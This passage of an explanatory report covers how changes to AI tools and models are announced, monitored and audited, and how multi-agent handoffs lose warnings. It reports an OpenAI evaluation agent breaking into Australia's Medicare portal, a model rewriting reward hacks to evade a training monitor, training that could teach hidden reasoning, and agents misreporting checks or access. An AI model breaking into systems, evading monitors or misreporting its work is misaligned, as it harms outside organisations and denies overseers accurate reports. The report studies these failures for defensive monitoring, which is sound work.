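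Both the server and the client have to implement the protocol for a notice to work. GitLab's *Implement MCP List Changed Notification handler endpoint* is a request to make the company's server send the notification. A user of the programming tool Cursor, which acts as a client, reported in *MCP client update tools* that Cursor didn't request the list again after a notice, although it did when the user refreshed the timestamp on its configuration file. In *MCP: notifications/tools/list_changed not acted on mid-session*, another user described testing this with a server that added a second tool during a session and announced it. The new tool stayed unavailable until the session restarted, and the user found the same fault in Anthropic's Claude Code. Anthropic's documentation in September 2026 described Claude Code as refreshing its list after a notice, so the company may have since fixed the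 fault.

### Whether the old approval still holds

A client that does refresh its list must still determine whether the user's approval of the old tool covers the new one. The protocol's page on tools recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, but it has no rule about renewing approval after a change.

Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *SchemaCaps*, examined eight products in September 2026. They tested four of them with a server that altered a file-reading tool during a session. The tool kept its name and description but lost a restriction that had confined it to a sandbox and gained a field for a web address. For the other four products, they relied on source code or documentation. Six of the eight products did not ask for a new approval when a tool changed, and they couldn't determine whether the other two, Claude Desktop and Cursor, do. Three of the six are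 kits that other companies use to build products, and those companies could add their own check.

An update to Desktop Commander, a published tool, shows why it can matter to get a user's approval again after a tool changes. Version 0.1.34 let an agent run a command. Version 0.1.35 also let the agent choose the *shell*, the program that interprets the command. The update was compatible by the usual test, because every old request still worked. But a user who had decided which commands were safe in one shell hadn't considered what the same text might do in another.

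### How often tools change

Estimates of how often tools change depend heavily on what researchers count. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, studied the protocol's public registry in August 2026. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 51.1 per cent had changed their description, software packages or network address between versions. In 40.6 per cent, at least one change left every identifier the same. Kraishan calls these changes silent, though some may only reword a description. About 21 per cent of all 21,643 servers in the registry had changed, a lower share because many have only one version.

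The most worrying group is 370 servers that kept their names but moved to a different host. Most were probably routine migrations, as Kraishan acknowledges, but clients that had already installed one of these servers received no notice and couldn't distinguish a migration from a takeover.

Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the registry for 89 days and found that it changed more slowly. Within 30 days, 11.9 per cent of entries had changed in some way and 3.3 per cent had a new description. Neither study can show how often the tools themselves changed, because the registry doesn't store tool definitions.

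*MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tracked changes to tools through the release histories of 515 servers. By the latest release, maintainers had modified 32.5 per cent of the original tools and withdrawn another 22.1 per cent.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether agents cope with altered tools. They had language models modify 123 servers in realistic ways, then gave agents the same tasks on the old and new versions. Task fulfilment fell by 13.7 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 14.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents received the new definitions, so a missing notice can't explain the drop. The researchers had checked that the tasks were solvable with the original tools, and a few may have become harder with the new ones, which may account for some of the drop. Still, the result suggests that an agent can receive an accurate description of a change and handle it badly.

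### What relays lose

The engineer who makes a change seldom writes directly to the engineer who needs to know about it. The invented firm's notice might go to its customer-relations staff, then to a cloud platform that resells the model, then to the screening company's purchasing department, its head of engineering and the router's team leader. If each of these five relays passes on 95 per cent of notices, and their failures are independent, the share that arrives is

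0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77, or 77 per cent.

To deliver 95 per cent through the whole chain, each relay would have to pass on about 99 per cent.

The relays' failures may well not be independent. If each of five relays drops a different 5 per cent of the notices, 75 per cent arrive, whereas if all five drop the same 5 per cent, 95 per cent arrive. There could still be a systematic gap in the second case. If every relay discards notices marked "minor", for example, a notice that describes a recalibration as a minor repair will never get through.

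If the firm also sends a direct message, and that message also arrives 95 per cent of the time and fails independently of the chain, at least one of the two gets through 98.9 per cent of the time. Acknowledgement can improve delivery through the chain itself. If the router's engineers must confirm receipt and the firm resends the notice once when they don't, delivery rises from 77 to about 95 per cent, again assuming independence. The confirmation has to come from the engineers, because one from the purchasing department would show only that the notice had got that far.

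Relays also add delay. *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (2026) describes a gateway through which a company's agents find tools. The gateway updates its index every 15 minutes, so agents may search old definitions for up to that long unless somebody forces a refresh. People who relay a notice usually take longer, and they may shorten it. For example, "High scores are now lower, so recheck any fixed cut-off" can easily become "scoring update, no action expected".

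### Too many notices

Maintainers could avoid misjudging which changes matter by announcing all of them, but readers would then have more notices to get through. Ameur and colleagues analysed 604 releases of 39 servers and counted how often users would have had to re-approve an existing tool under different rules.

| When the client asks again | Questions |
|---|---|
| After any change to the tool's definition, including its description | 2,004 |
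| After any change to its input schema | 1,197 |
| When the new schema may let the tool accept something new | 645 |
| When old requests would stop working | 617 |

Among the changes that left old requests valid, the researchers identified at least 76 that added or widened an input affecting what a tool acts on, where it sends data or how it runs. Based on that count, the first rule prompts about 26 questions for each such change, and the third prompts eight or nine. The fourth rule prompts the fewest questions but misses all 76 changes.

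The third rule, the researchers' own proposal, lets a tool continue without a question if only its description changes. A server could therefore change the tool's behaviour at the same time, and nobody would be asked to check. They also concede that 645 questions over 21 months would tempt people to approve without reading. A single user is unlikely to have all 39 servers, but the researchers haven't tested how real users respond.

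Bharti found that three-quarters of the servers observed often enough never changed, while the most active 5 per cent produced 61 per cent of all changes. Somebody who subscribed to every notice would hear mostly about a few busy servers and could easily miss the rare message about a quiet one. Bharti recommends rechecking a description whenever it changes and checking the whole registry periodically, instead of concentrating on servers that changed often in the past. When checks were limited to 5 per cent of servers, concentrating on those servers caught only about a fifth of the known servers whose descriptions changed next.

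### Legal duties to tell others

Some maintainers have a legal duty to give notice, mostly to regulators and direct customers. *Article 25* of the EU AI Act (European Commission) requires the maker of a high-risk AI system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the suppliers will provide. Whether a supplier must announce a change therefore depends on the contract. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) notes an exemption for suppliers of free and open-source components, which doesn't cover general-purpose models. According to the law-firm note *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), recent amendments also require a system's original maker to cooperate with a company that later modifies it.

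Article 53 requires makers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation current and make it available to companies that build on the models. Making a document available is a weaker duty than sending a notice, since the companies may never open the new version.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. They may send an incomplete report first and add to it later. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists deadlines of two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. The five-day deadline it lists for serious cybersecurity breaches comes from the EU's code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models, not from Article 73.

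artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the start date. But as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* reports, EU negotiators agreed to postpone the obligations on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment and border management, and to 2 August 2028 for safety components of products. The reporting duty will probably have little practical effect before then.

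In the United States, makers of medical devices normally need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they change a device significantly. In a *predetermined change control plan*, the maker describes the changes it expects to make to the device's AI software, how it will test them and what effects they could have. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application.

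In the countries that apply it, UN Regulation 156 requires vehicle manufacturers to have a process for identifying which other vehicle systems a software update affects. This goes further than the other rules do on finding dependent systems.

| Rule | What triggers notice | Who receives it | How soon | What escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 25 | Whatever the supply contract specifies | The maker of the high-risk system | As the contract sets | Most open-source components; systems that aren't high-risk |
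| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Offering a general-purpose model, then keeping its documentation current | Companies that build on the model | No fixed deadline for each change | Changes too small for the documentation; many open models |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident | National authorities | Within 15 days of learning of it, sooner for some harms | Near misses and lesser harms |
| FDA change control plan | A significant change outside the plan; for users, changes that alter the labelling | The FDA; users | Before release to the FDA; to users as the plan sets | A supplier's silent change inside the device, until the maker notices |
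| UN Regulation 156 | An update that affects approved characteristics; any over-the-air update | The approval authority; the vehicle's user | Before the update, and again afterwards for the user | Probably changes on outside servers that the vehicle consults |

### The Medicare portal

These rules apply within supply chains and to regulated products, so they offer little to an outsider harmed by someone else's AI system. Services Australia, which runs the country's public health insurance programme, Medicare, was in that position in 2026. It had not bought the AI agent that entered its statistics portal and had no reason to expect it.

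During an internal OpenAI evaluation, an agent was researching public spending on medicine. After failing to get non-public data from another government institute, it turned to the Medicare portal. Without a password, it got the server to run commands sent through the public reporting page. It read program files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* dates the access to 18 June, which was early morning on 19 June in eastern Australia. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

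Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

| Australian date | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
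| 11 September, 2.12 pm | The agency's cybersecurity team finds the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The team confirms the weakness, and the agency takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident | 92 |
| 24 September | The government's announcement becomes public in Australia | 97 |

OpenAI recognised the problem late because it wasn't looking for it. It found the access during a review of past agent activity across billions of evaluation and training runs. It began the review after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July.

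The email was reasonably good. It explained how the agent had got in and what it had read, and it offered evidence and a briefing. But OpenAI sent it to an address meant for security tips from the public. The agency said it checked that inbox daily, yet the message waited almost 36 hours. Officials then rated the incident as low impact, and the news moved slowly from the cybersecurity team to the minister's office and on to the prime minister's. On 19 September the minister's office asked whether anyone had involved Australia's AI Safety Institute, and the agency's security chief replied that nobody had.

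OpenAI caused the longest avoidable delay. At least 29 days passed between its internal record and the email. OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations about its agents' activity, and warning them all without checking first could have raised many false alarms. But Services Australia could have taken the portal offline knowing only its address and the way in. For at least 34 days after OpenAI recorded the weakness, it stayed open to anyone who found it.

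At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, accepted this criticism. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he told the committee "it is better to inform even with partial information" and to use several government channels. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had already criticised OpenAI's delay and said that investigators would also examine why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

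The government is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, which OpenAI told the committee it would welcome. When a reporting deadline starts would matter as much as how long it is. If the period began only after a company had finished investigating, OpenAI's 29 days might not have counted as a delay.

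## Monitoring for changes nobody announced

OpenAI couldn't have warned Services Australia in June, because it didn't yet know what its agent had done. When a maintainer doesn't know about a change or its effects, downstream teams and overseers have to find the problem by measurement.

Most teams already measure whether a service is running, how quickly it replies and how many requests end in an error. These checks suit ordinary web services, which tend to crash or slow down when something is wrong. But a changed model usually sends well-formed replies at the normal speed, as did the retrieval system whose answers were poor for 11 days. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes *operational monitoring*, which covers whether the infrastructure provides a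 consistent service, from *functionality monitoring*, which covers whether the system still works as intended.

### What to measure instead

The invented screening company could have caught the recalibration in several ways, some of them within an hour. It could also monitor the *input distribution*, which is the mix of lengths, languages and topics in the messages it receives. This is the natural way to spot new slang or a new group of users, but it would not have revealed the recalibration, because the messages hadn't changed.

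Monitoring the *output distribution* would have revealed the change quickly. If 10,000 messages a day arrive evenly, at about 417 an hour, the number scoring above 0.8 falls from about 21 an hour to about 4. An alarm set to go off when eight or fewer messages in an hour score above 0.8 would catch the change in its first hour 97 per cent of the time and give a false alarm about once a month. Real traffic rises and falls through the day and week, so the company would need different limits for a Monday morning and a Saturday night.

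A *canary set* is a fixed set of test inputs that a team runs repeatedly. The 400 harmful messages from the company's contract test could serve as one. Sending all 400 every hour would nearly double the number of messages the company pays to have scored, but sending 25 an hour would add 6 per cent. About 22 of the 25 would score above 0.8 before the change and about 6 after it. Because the messages stay the same, a quiet week can't explain the drop, but the team also can't learn anything from the set about kinds of message it doesn't contain.

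The company could also measure *agreement between versions* by sending live messages to both the current model and a pinned older one. The recalibrated model would disagree with the old one about 400 messages a day, and each time its score would be below the cut-off and the old model's above it. But if the firm had applied its function to every snapshot, both versions would have changed and would still agree. Comparing the current model's replies with ones saved before the change would avoid this problem.

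These measurements can show that something changed, but somebody has to check final outcomes to see whether the change did harm. Reviewers could open 200 randomly chosen unsent messages a day and raise an alarm if four or more were harmful. That would catch the recalibration on the first day about 86 per cent of the time, with a false alarm roughly every three months. In other systems, outcomes take much longer to appear. A lender, for example, may not learn for a year that its model approved a bad loan. In the studies that Rao and colleagues reviewed, correct answers for live cases often arrive late, cost a lot or never arrive.

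| Measurement | Earliest likely signal of the recalibration | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Input distribution | None | Any change inside the model |
| Output distribution | One hour | New errors that cancel out in the totals |
| Canary set | The next run | Cases unlike those in the set |
| Agreement between versions | One hour | A change that affects both versions |
| Final outcomes | The end of the first day | Rare harms, unless the sample is large |

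### Testing whether two sets of replies differ

The screening company can count scores above a cut-off. A team whose model writes text has a harder job, because even an unchanged model seldom gives the same long reply twice. The team can use a *two-sample test*, which measures how different two sets of replies are and estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference that large.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, applied such tests to companies that host models whose weights anyone can download. They compared each company's replies with replies from the published weights. Their measure of difference is the *maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD:

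MMD = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2 · E[k(p, q)].

Here p and p′ are two replies from the trusted copy, q and q′ are two from the service, k measures how similar two replies are, and E is the average over many pairs. If both sources give the same mix of replies, the three averages are equal and the MMD is zero. If replies resemble others from their own source more than those from the other source, the MMD is positive. The best k that Gao and colleagues found counts the positions at which the two replies have the same token.

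As a small example, suppose the trusted copy continues a sentence with "the cat sat", "the cat ran" and "the dog sat". The service gives "a dog ran", "a dog sat" and "the dog ran". The three pairs within the first set match in 2, 2 and 1 positions, an average of 5/3, and the pairs within the second set have the same average. The nine mixed pairs have 10 matches between them, an average of 10/9. The estimated MMD is therefore

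5/3 + 5/3 − 2 × 10/9 = 10/9, or about 1.1.

To judge whether 1.1 is large, the auditor can use a *permutation test*. The auditor divides the six replies into two groups of three in every possible way and recalculates the MMD each time. Three of the ten divisions, including the real one, give 10/9, and none gives more. If the model had not changed, a difference this large would turn up about 30 per cent of the time, so the six replies are no evidence of a change and the auditor needs to collect more.

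In simulations, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts with an average of ten replies to each, and accepted a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. They tested models altered to run at lower numerical precision or to add a *watermark*, a hidden pattern that marks text as machine-made. The median chance of detecting an altered model was 77.4 per cent, but the test was much less likely to detect a model that differed only in using 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers. More than half the time, the test also detected a model that they had trained further on computer code, even though the prompts were passages from Wikipedia. A canary set can therefore sometimes reveal a change aimed at a different kind of work.

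In the summer of 2024, they then audited 31 endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models at nine companies. Eleven differed from the published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. On one test, Perplexity's version of a small Llama model was about as far from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and states that none of the audited companies knew of the work before publication.

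These results don't show what the same companies serve now, or that customers got worse answers. On a set of programming problems, the size of the MMD accounted for only about 39 per cent of the variation in how much accuracy differed.

### Later tests of model identity

An MMD test needs a trusted copy of the model for comparison. Anyone with enough computing power can run an open model, but customers of a closed model have only the provider's service. They can save replies today and compare them with replies next month, which tests whether the service has changed but not whether it was originally the advertised model.

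Later researchers have mostly worried about dishonest providers, who might substitute a cheaper model and give better answers to requests they recognise as an auditor's. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test whose requests look like normal traffic. For each prompt, the auditor takes one reply from the service and typically 100 from a copy of the advertised model, then ranks the service's reply among the others by the probability the copy assigns to each. If the service runs the same model, every rank is equally likely, so ranks that cluster at one end indicate a different model. In the paper's experiments, the test detected changes more often than earlier methods with the same number of requests.

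*DiFR* (2025) contrasts methods that compare the overall spread of replies with checks that use a shared random seed. If the auditor and an honest provider use the same seed, the provider's model should choose nearly the same words as the auditor's copy, so the auditor can compare replies word by word. But this requires the provider's cooperation.

Some services can also return the probabilities a model used to choose its words. By tracking these, Chauvin and colleagues could detect a change as small as a single step of further training, at a fraction of the cost of other methods. But only 23 per cent of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return these probabilities.

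Changes are hardest to detect when a provider swaps the model for only some requests. If 5 per cent of replies come from a cheaper model, the average reply barely changes. *API-TAIL* (2026), by TokenRhythm Technologies, therefore looks for individual replies that the advertised model would be very unlikely to give. A partial swap leaves most replies unchanged and makes a few very odd, whereas a changed setting tends to make all of them slightly more or less typical. The company reports better detection than with adapted versions of the MMD and rank tests, though it ran that comparison itself.

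An accidental error can look the same as a deliberate partial swap. In August 2025, a routing error at Anthropic at first sent 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. At that rate, an auditor would have needed to send about 370 requests for a 95 per cent chance that at least one was misrouted.

### Alarms about harmless variation

A sensitive test also detects changes that don't matter to users. A provider may move to new chips, adjust its default settings or add a line to the system prompt, and the replies will shift slightly. *KBF* (2026), which identifies models by the limits of what they can recall, lists tolerance of such differences as a requirement for a useful audit.

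To avoid flagging harmless differences in precision, Gao and colleagues compared each service with two trusted copies, one at 32-bit and one at 16-bit precision, and flagged it only if it differed from both. This keeps the false-alarm rate for honest providers at either precision within the chosen limit, but makes real changes harder to detect. *API-TAIL* extends the idea to a range of legitimate settings.

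Frequent testing produces more false alarms. A test with a 1 per cent error rate, run once a day on one endpoint, gives between three and four false alarms a year, whereas Chauvin and colleagues' 2025 monitoring found only 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year. Running the test hourly on all 189 endpoints in that study would produce about 45 false alarms a day. Continuous monitoring therefore needs a much stricter threshold than a single audit. Requiring two alarms in a row removes most false alarms caused by chance, but not those caused by a harmless change that lasts, such as new chips.

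Live data cause another difficulty because a permutation test assumes that the order of the replies doesn't matter. Pan and colleagues warn that data arriving over time often break this assumption. After a football match, for instance, thousands of similar messages may reach the screening company within an hour. A test that treats them as independent will falsely indicate that the system has changed.

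The best defence is to measure something close to the decision being made. The screening company needs to know whether harmful messages still score above 0.8, not whether the scoring model's outputs have shifted in general.

### Looking for rare events

Some failures are too rare to alter any average. Suppose an agent does something dangerous in 1 of every 10,000 runs, and reviewers read randomly chosen runs to find out. The chance that *n* runs include at least one dangerous run is

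1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ.

For this to reach 95 per cent, *n* has to be about 30,000. As a rule of thumb, the number needed is three divided by the rate.

Reviewers who read 1,000 of the agent's 100,000 daily runs need 30 days to read 30,000. If 1 run in 10,000 is dangerous, about 300 dangerous runs will have happened by then. If the reviewers find none in the 30,000 they read, they can conclude only that the rate is probably below 1 in 10,000, assuming they recognise every dangerous run they read. If they recognise half, they need to read 60,000 runs to draw the same conclusion.

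An automatic detector can check every run, which solves the sampling problem but creates another. Suppose it catches 99 per cent of dangerous runs and wrongly flags 1 per cent of normal ones. Over 100,000 runs, it would produce these averages:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous runs | 9.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Normal runs | 999.9 | 98,990.1 | 99,990 |
| Total | 1,009.8 | 98,990.2 | 100,000 |

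About 10 of the 1,010 alerts are real. At five minutes each, reading them all would take 84 hours, and people who find nothing in 99 alerts out of 100 may start to skim. The detector is still very useful, because 1,010 randomly chosen runs would contain a dangerous one only about a tenth of the time. But "99 per cent accurate" describes it poorly, since a detector that never raised an alarm would be right about 99.99 per cent of runs.

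The detector would have to flag only about 1 normal run in 10,000 for half its alerts to be real. If a second detector with the same error rates as the first checked only the alerts, and the two made independent mistakes, about ten real alerts and ten false ones would remain. The mistakes of two detectors built on the same model probably aren't independent, because agents that share a model often fail on the same tasks.

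Random sampling is still worthwhile alongside a detector, because a person reading random runs may find kinds of events that the detector's designers didn't anticipate.

### How monitors fail without anyone noticing

A monitor is a component too, and changes elsewhere can break it. In the simplest case, its data stop arriving, so it raises no alerts and its screen looks the same as it would on a quiet day. Before the 2003 blackout, grid operators in Ohio relied on an alarm system without realizing it had failed.

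A format change can have the same effect. Suppose the outside firm renames the field "score" to "risk_score", and the screening company's monitor treats a missing score as zero. The monitor will still process every message, but it will read every score as zero and miss the high ones.

A monitor can also miss activity when somebody adds a new use of the system, or changes how an existing one is handled, without connecting it to the monitor. Anthropic's classifiers for biological-weapons content did not run on its human-feedback traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports 133 million exchanges with contractors. A blog post, *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), claims that the switch that turned off blocking also turned off the classifier's logs. If so, the records that might have revealed the problem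 were missing too.

The hardest failure to spot occurs when a monitor has all the right data but a condition it relies on no longer holds. For example, some AI companies monitor the reasoning a model writes before it acts, looking for signs that it plans to cheat or deceive. This works only if the written reasoning remains a fair guide to what the model will do.

Training can undermine the monitoring of a model's reasoning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program called a *grader* scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader has access to the model's reasoning, it may give higher scores to reasoning that looks good. The model could then learn to cheat without mentioning the plan in its reasoning. The monitor would report fewer problems even though its own code had not changed. Developers therefore try to withhold the reasoning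 from the grader.

In its April 2026 risk report for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had let graders see the model's reasoning in about 8 per cent of reinforcement-learning episodes. The error affected office tasks, tasks that used a computer's graphical interface, and a small set of science and engineering problems. It also affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic is uncertain how much the error changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but thinks it may have affected the model's ability to keep secrets or to reason without writing its reasoning down.

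In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Redwood Research criticised Anthropic for taking so long to notice and pointed to an earlier error of the same kind. But Redwood also noted that Anthropic's safety case doesn't depend much on reading the model's chain of thought (CoT), its written reasoning, and didn't consider the errors typical of the company's safety work. The disclosure shows that the condition failed, but not that any monitor missed something as a result.

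### Monitoring the monitor

A *heartbeat* is a signal that a monitor sends at fixed intervals to show that it is running. Another program, preferably running on separate equipment so that one power cut can't stop both, has to raise an alarm when the signal stops. The screening company would learn more if each heartbeat also included the number of messages checked in the past hour, which it could compare with the number its router had handled. That comparison still wouldn't reveal the renamed field, since the monitor would have counted every message.

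The company could use a *planted test event*, putting a message it knows to be harmful into the live stream and checking that an alert reaches the shift lead's screen. If the detector had come to catch only half of such messages, five planted messages a day would expose the decline on 97 per cent of days. The company would have to remove the planted messages from its statistics and vary them so that nobody tunes the detector to the test.

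Anthropic did something similar with the monitor that looks for problems during training. It gave a key part of the monitor realistic examples of *reward hacks*, which are ways of getting a high score without doing the task properly. The monitor flagged about 90 per cent of the hacks often enough that Anthropic would have rated them as severe issues. It was unreliable on some hacks in which the model did only the part of the task that counted towards the score. It also missed one because a training prompt had described the behaviour as permissible. Anthropic uses such prompts as a safety measure, to keep bad habits learned in training from spreading to other situations.

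Anthropic then had Mythos Preview rewrite hacks that the monitor had reliably caught. A single attempt made them harder to detect, but none fell below the level that would count as severe. About 40 per cent fell below it when the model could make up to 50 attempts and read the monitor's explanations in between. Anthropic considers this second test unrealistically hard because it doesn't train its models against this monitor. That is reasonable as long as the monitor stays out of training, but a similar condition had just failed for the written reasoning.

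A *coverage inventory* lists every use of the system and whether each monitor covers it. People forget to update lists, so it helps to build the inventory from records kept for another reason, such as bills or server logs. Comparing the number of exchanges served with the number classified would probably have exposed the gap in Anthropic's feedback traffic long before it reached 133 million. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, reported that the company had extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced agents and was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

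None of these three checks would have caught the error with the graders. To catch such an error, developers need to write down the conditions a monitor relies on and test each one. For example, they could place a unique string in the model's reasoning and search for it in what the grader received. They would also have to repeat these tests because, as Pan and colleagues point out, evidence about a system goes out of date when its model, documents or tools change.

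### What each company can see

A monitor can only measure what its owner has access to, and in a system built from several companies' products, no company has access to everything. The outside firm knows how its scores are distributed but not which messages turned out to be harmful, while the screening company, whose reviewers confirm which messages are harmful, can't inspect the model.

Rao and colleagues found this complaint repeatedly when they gathered evidence for NIST. They held three workshops in 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. Participants had difficulty keeping logs for systems whose parts run separately, and they couldn't see how outside applications would handle their data. Some didn't know which AI services their colleagues were using through personal accounts. Others had no agreed threshold for acting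 on a deviation and no plan for how to respond once they detected one. The report collects opinions, so it can't show how common each problem is or which has caused the most harm.

Xing and Lin (2025), in *Looking Forward*, argue for shared monitoring across all layers of a system, from hardware to agents, because related anomalies can stay hidden when each team watches only its own layer. Anthropic, for example, was slow to connect its load change of 29 August 2025 with that day's complaints. Xing and Lin propose shared monitoring as a research direction and don't test it.

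The obstacles to shared monitoring are mostly technical within one company, but between companies privacy is often a larger obstacle. According to work that Rao and colleagues reviewed, activity logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent, and promises to business customers may rule out sharing even when the law allows it. Removing names isn't always enough, because the times and details of an agent's actions can identify its user. Companies also withhold information to protect trade secrets or avoid legal liability. Workshop participants said there was little incentive to report incidents at all.

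Summary figures avoid some of these problems. Each hour, the screening company could send the outside firm the share of messages scoring above the company's cut-off, without revealing any messages. If the firm received these figures from 50 customers and most of the figures dropped in the same hour, it could rule out a quiet week at any one customer as the cause and look for a change in its own model. It would still have to ask its customers which harmful messages had got through.

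## Handing work and warnings to people

The person who has to act on reports from monitors and agents usually receives only a short version. Suppose the invented screening company uses three agents to prepare cases for its reviewers. One collects a user's messages, another searches for earlier complaints about the user, and the last writes a recommendation. Part of the archive is offline, so the second agent reports "no complaints in the past 30 days; older records unavailable". The third shortens this to "no earlier complaints". The reviewer assumes the search covered all the records and leaves the account open.

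The second agent's report was accurate. The summary dropped the limits of the search, which were the reviewer's only reason to look further.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar failure among agents that forecast the outcomes of prediction markets. In one case, the agents worked in sequence, and the later ones settled on a confident probability without checking whether the evidence passed to them had any substance.

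An agent can report "no earlier complaints" after either a full or a partial search of the complaints. The reviewer can't tell which it was by reading the report more carefully, and has to go back to the archive or ask what the agent searched. In *The Ineliminable Anchor*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that if a good run and a bad run leave the same record, nobody can tell them apart from that record alone. Their example is an invented reference in a bibliography, which can look exactly like a real one until somebody searches for the cited paper.

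### How agents fail each other

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced MAST, a widely used classification of failures in multi-agent systems. The paper's dataset contains 1,642 traces (full records of runs) from seven frameworks for building teams of agents. MAST sorts the failures into 14 modes in three groups: system design, misalignment between agents, and checking of the work.

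Human experts developed the categories by reading traces, then tested whether different people would apply them in the same way. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The human annotators reached a kappa of 0.88, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. Two people would get that score if they agreed on 94 per cent of labels and chance alone would produce 50 per cent agreement (0.44/0.50). A language model that labelled traces in the annotators' place reached 0.77 against the human labels. The study marks only 210 traces as human-annotated, so most of the results depend on the model's labels.

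Misalignment between agents accounted for 32.3 per cent of the failures. This group includes failing to ask for clarification (6.8 per cent), ignoring another agent's input (1.9 per cent) and withholding information (0.8 per cent). In one case of withholding, an agent in charge of a phone app had information about the kind of username the login required but didn't pass it to the supervising agent, which kept trying the wrong kind and eventually gave up.

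Poor checking was much more common than withholding. Incorrect verification made up 9.1 per cent of failures, and missing or incomplete verification another 8.2 per cent. One team of agents wrote a chess program and approved it after superficial checks, such as whether the code compiled. The program didn't follow the rules of chess, so a note saying it was "verified" would have misled anyone who received it.

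These percentages are rough. *Maat* (2026) notes that they have changed between revisions of the study, and an annotator may easily overlook withheld information because the trace doesn't show what an agent should have passed on. But newer models also have trouble with checking. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same categories to agents carrying out investigations and found incorrect verification in 66 per cent of failed runs with Gemini 3 Flash, compared with 14 per cent of successful ones. For GPT-OSS-120B the figures were 94 and 50 per cent, so an incorrect check doesn't always make a run fail.

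*Maat* proposes running fixed checks, written in ordinary code, whenever one agent hands work to another. The checks test, for example, whether all required fields are present and whether names and other details still match the earlier handoff. If the screening company required a "records not searched" field, the third agent couldn't drop the warning by leaving the field out without failing the check, but it could still fill in the field wrongly.

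### Agents with different employers

The agents in MAST mostly worked on one task for one developer, who could read all their messages and change any agent. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) studied agents that act for different people or organisations, such as a buyer and a seller. They recorded more than 2,500 runs of 488 scenarios. Each agent had its own isolated computer, with private documents and passwords, and could reach the others only by message.

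The researchers found no run in which an agent went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. Agents sometimes repeated a calculation, but they accepted statements about what a file contained or whether a website was reachable. One lead agent filed a report citing "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions" without opening any of the four. Another agent could have fetched web pages with a short program but reported that it had no access because its usual browser was off. When an agent reported that it lacked access in this way, the rest of the team accepted the report and nobody tried again.

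When agents delegated part of a task, they also sometimes dropped permissions and limits, such as a price ceiling or a requirement for approval. Some lead agents told their clients that a document was "not provided" when another agent had it and nobody had asked for it. A reader of the final report couldn't tell whether the document didn't exist or nobody had asked for it.

A warning can arrive intact and still have no effect. In one software-release scenario, the security agent marked a malicious package "BLOCK", but the release agent shipped it anyway. The security agent could send a warning but could not stop the release. Checks worked reliably only when the procedure ran them automatically, for example by comparing two results and stopping if they differed.

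Shekkizhar and colleagues used automated tagging for much of their analysis and checked the most important labels by hand. They tested each model with software suited to it, so they can't fully separate the model's effects from the software's. They therefore claim to show which failures occur, not how often. They also built the scenarios to expose such failures. Even so, they found no independent checking in any of the eight kinds of work, which is a strong reason not to assume that something "confirmed by another agent" has been checked.

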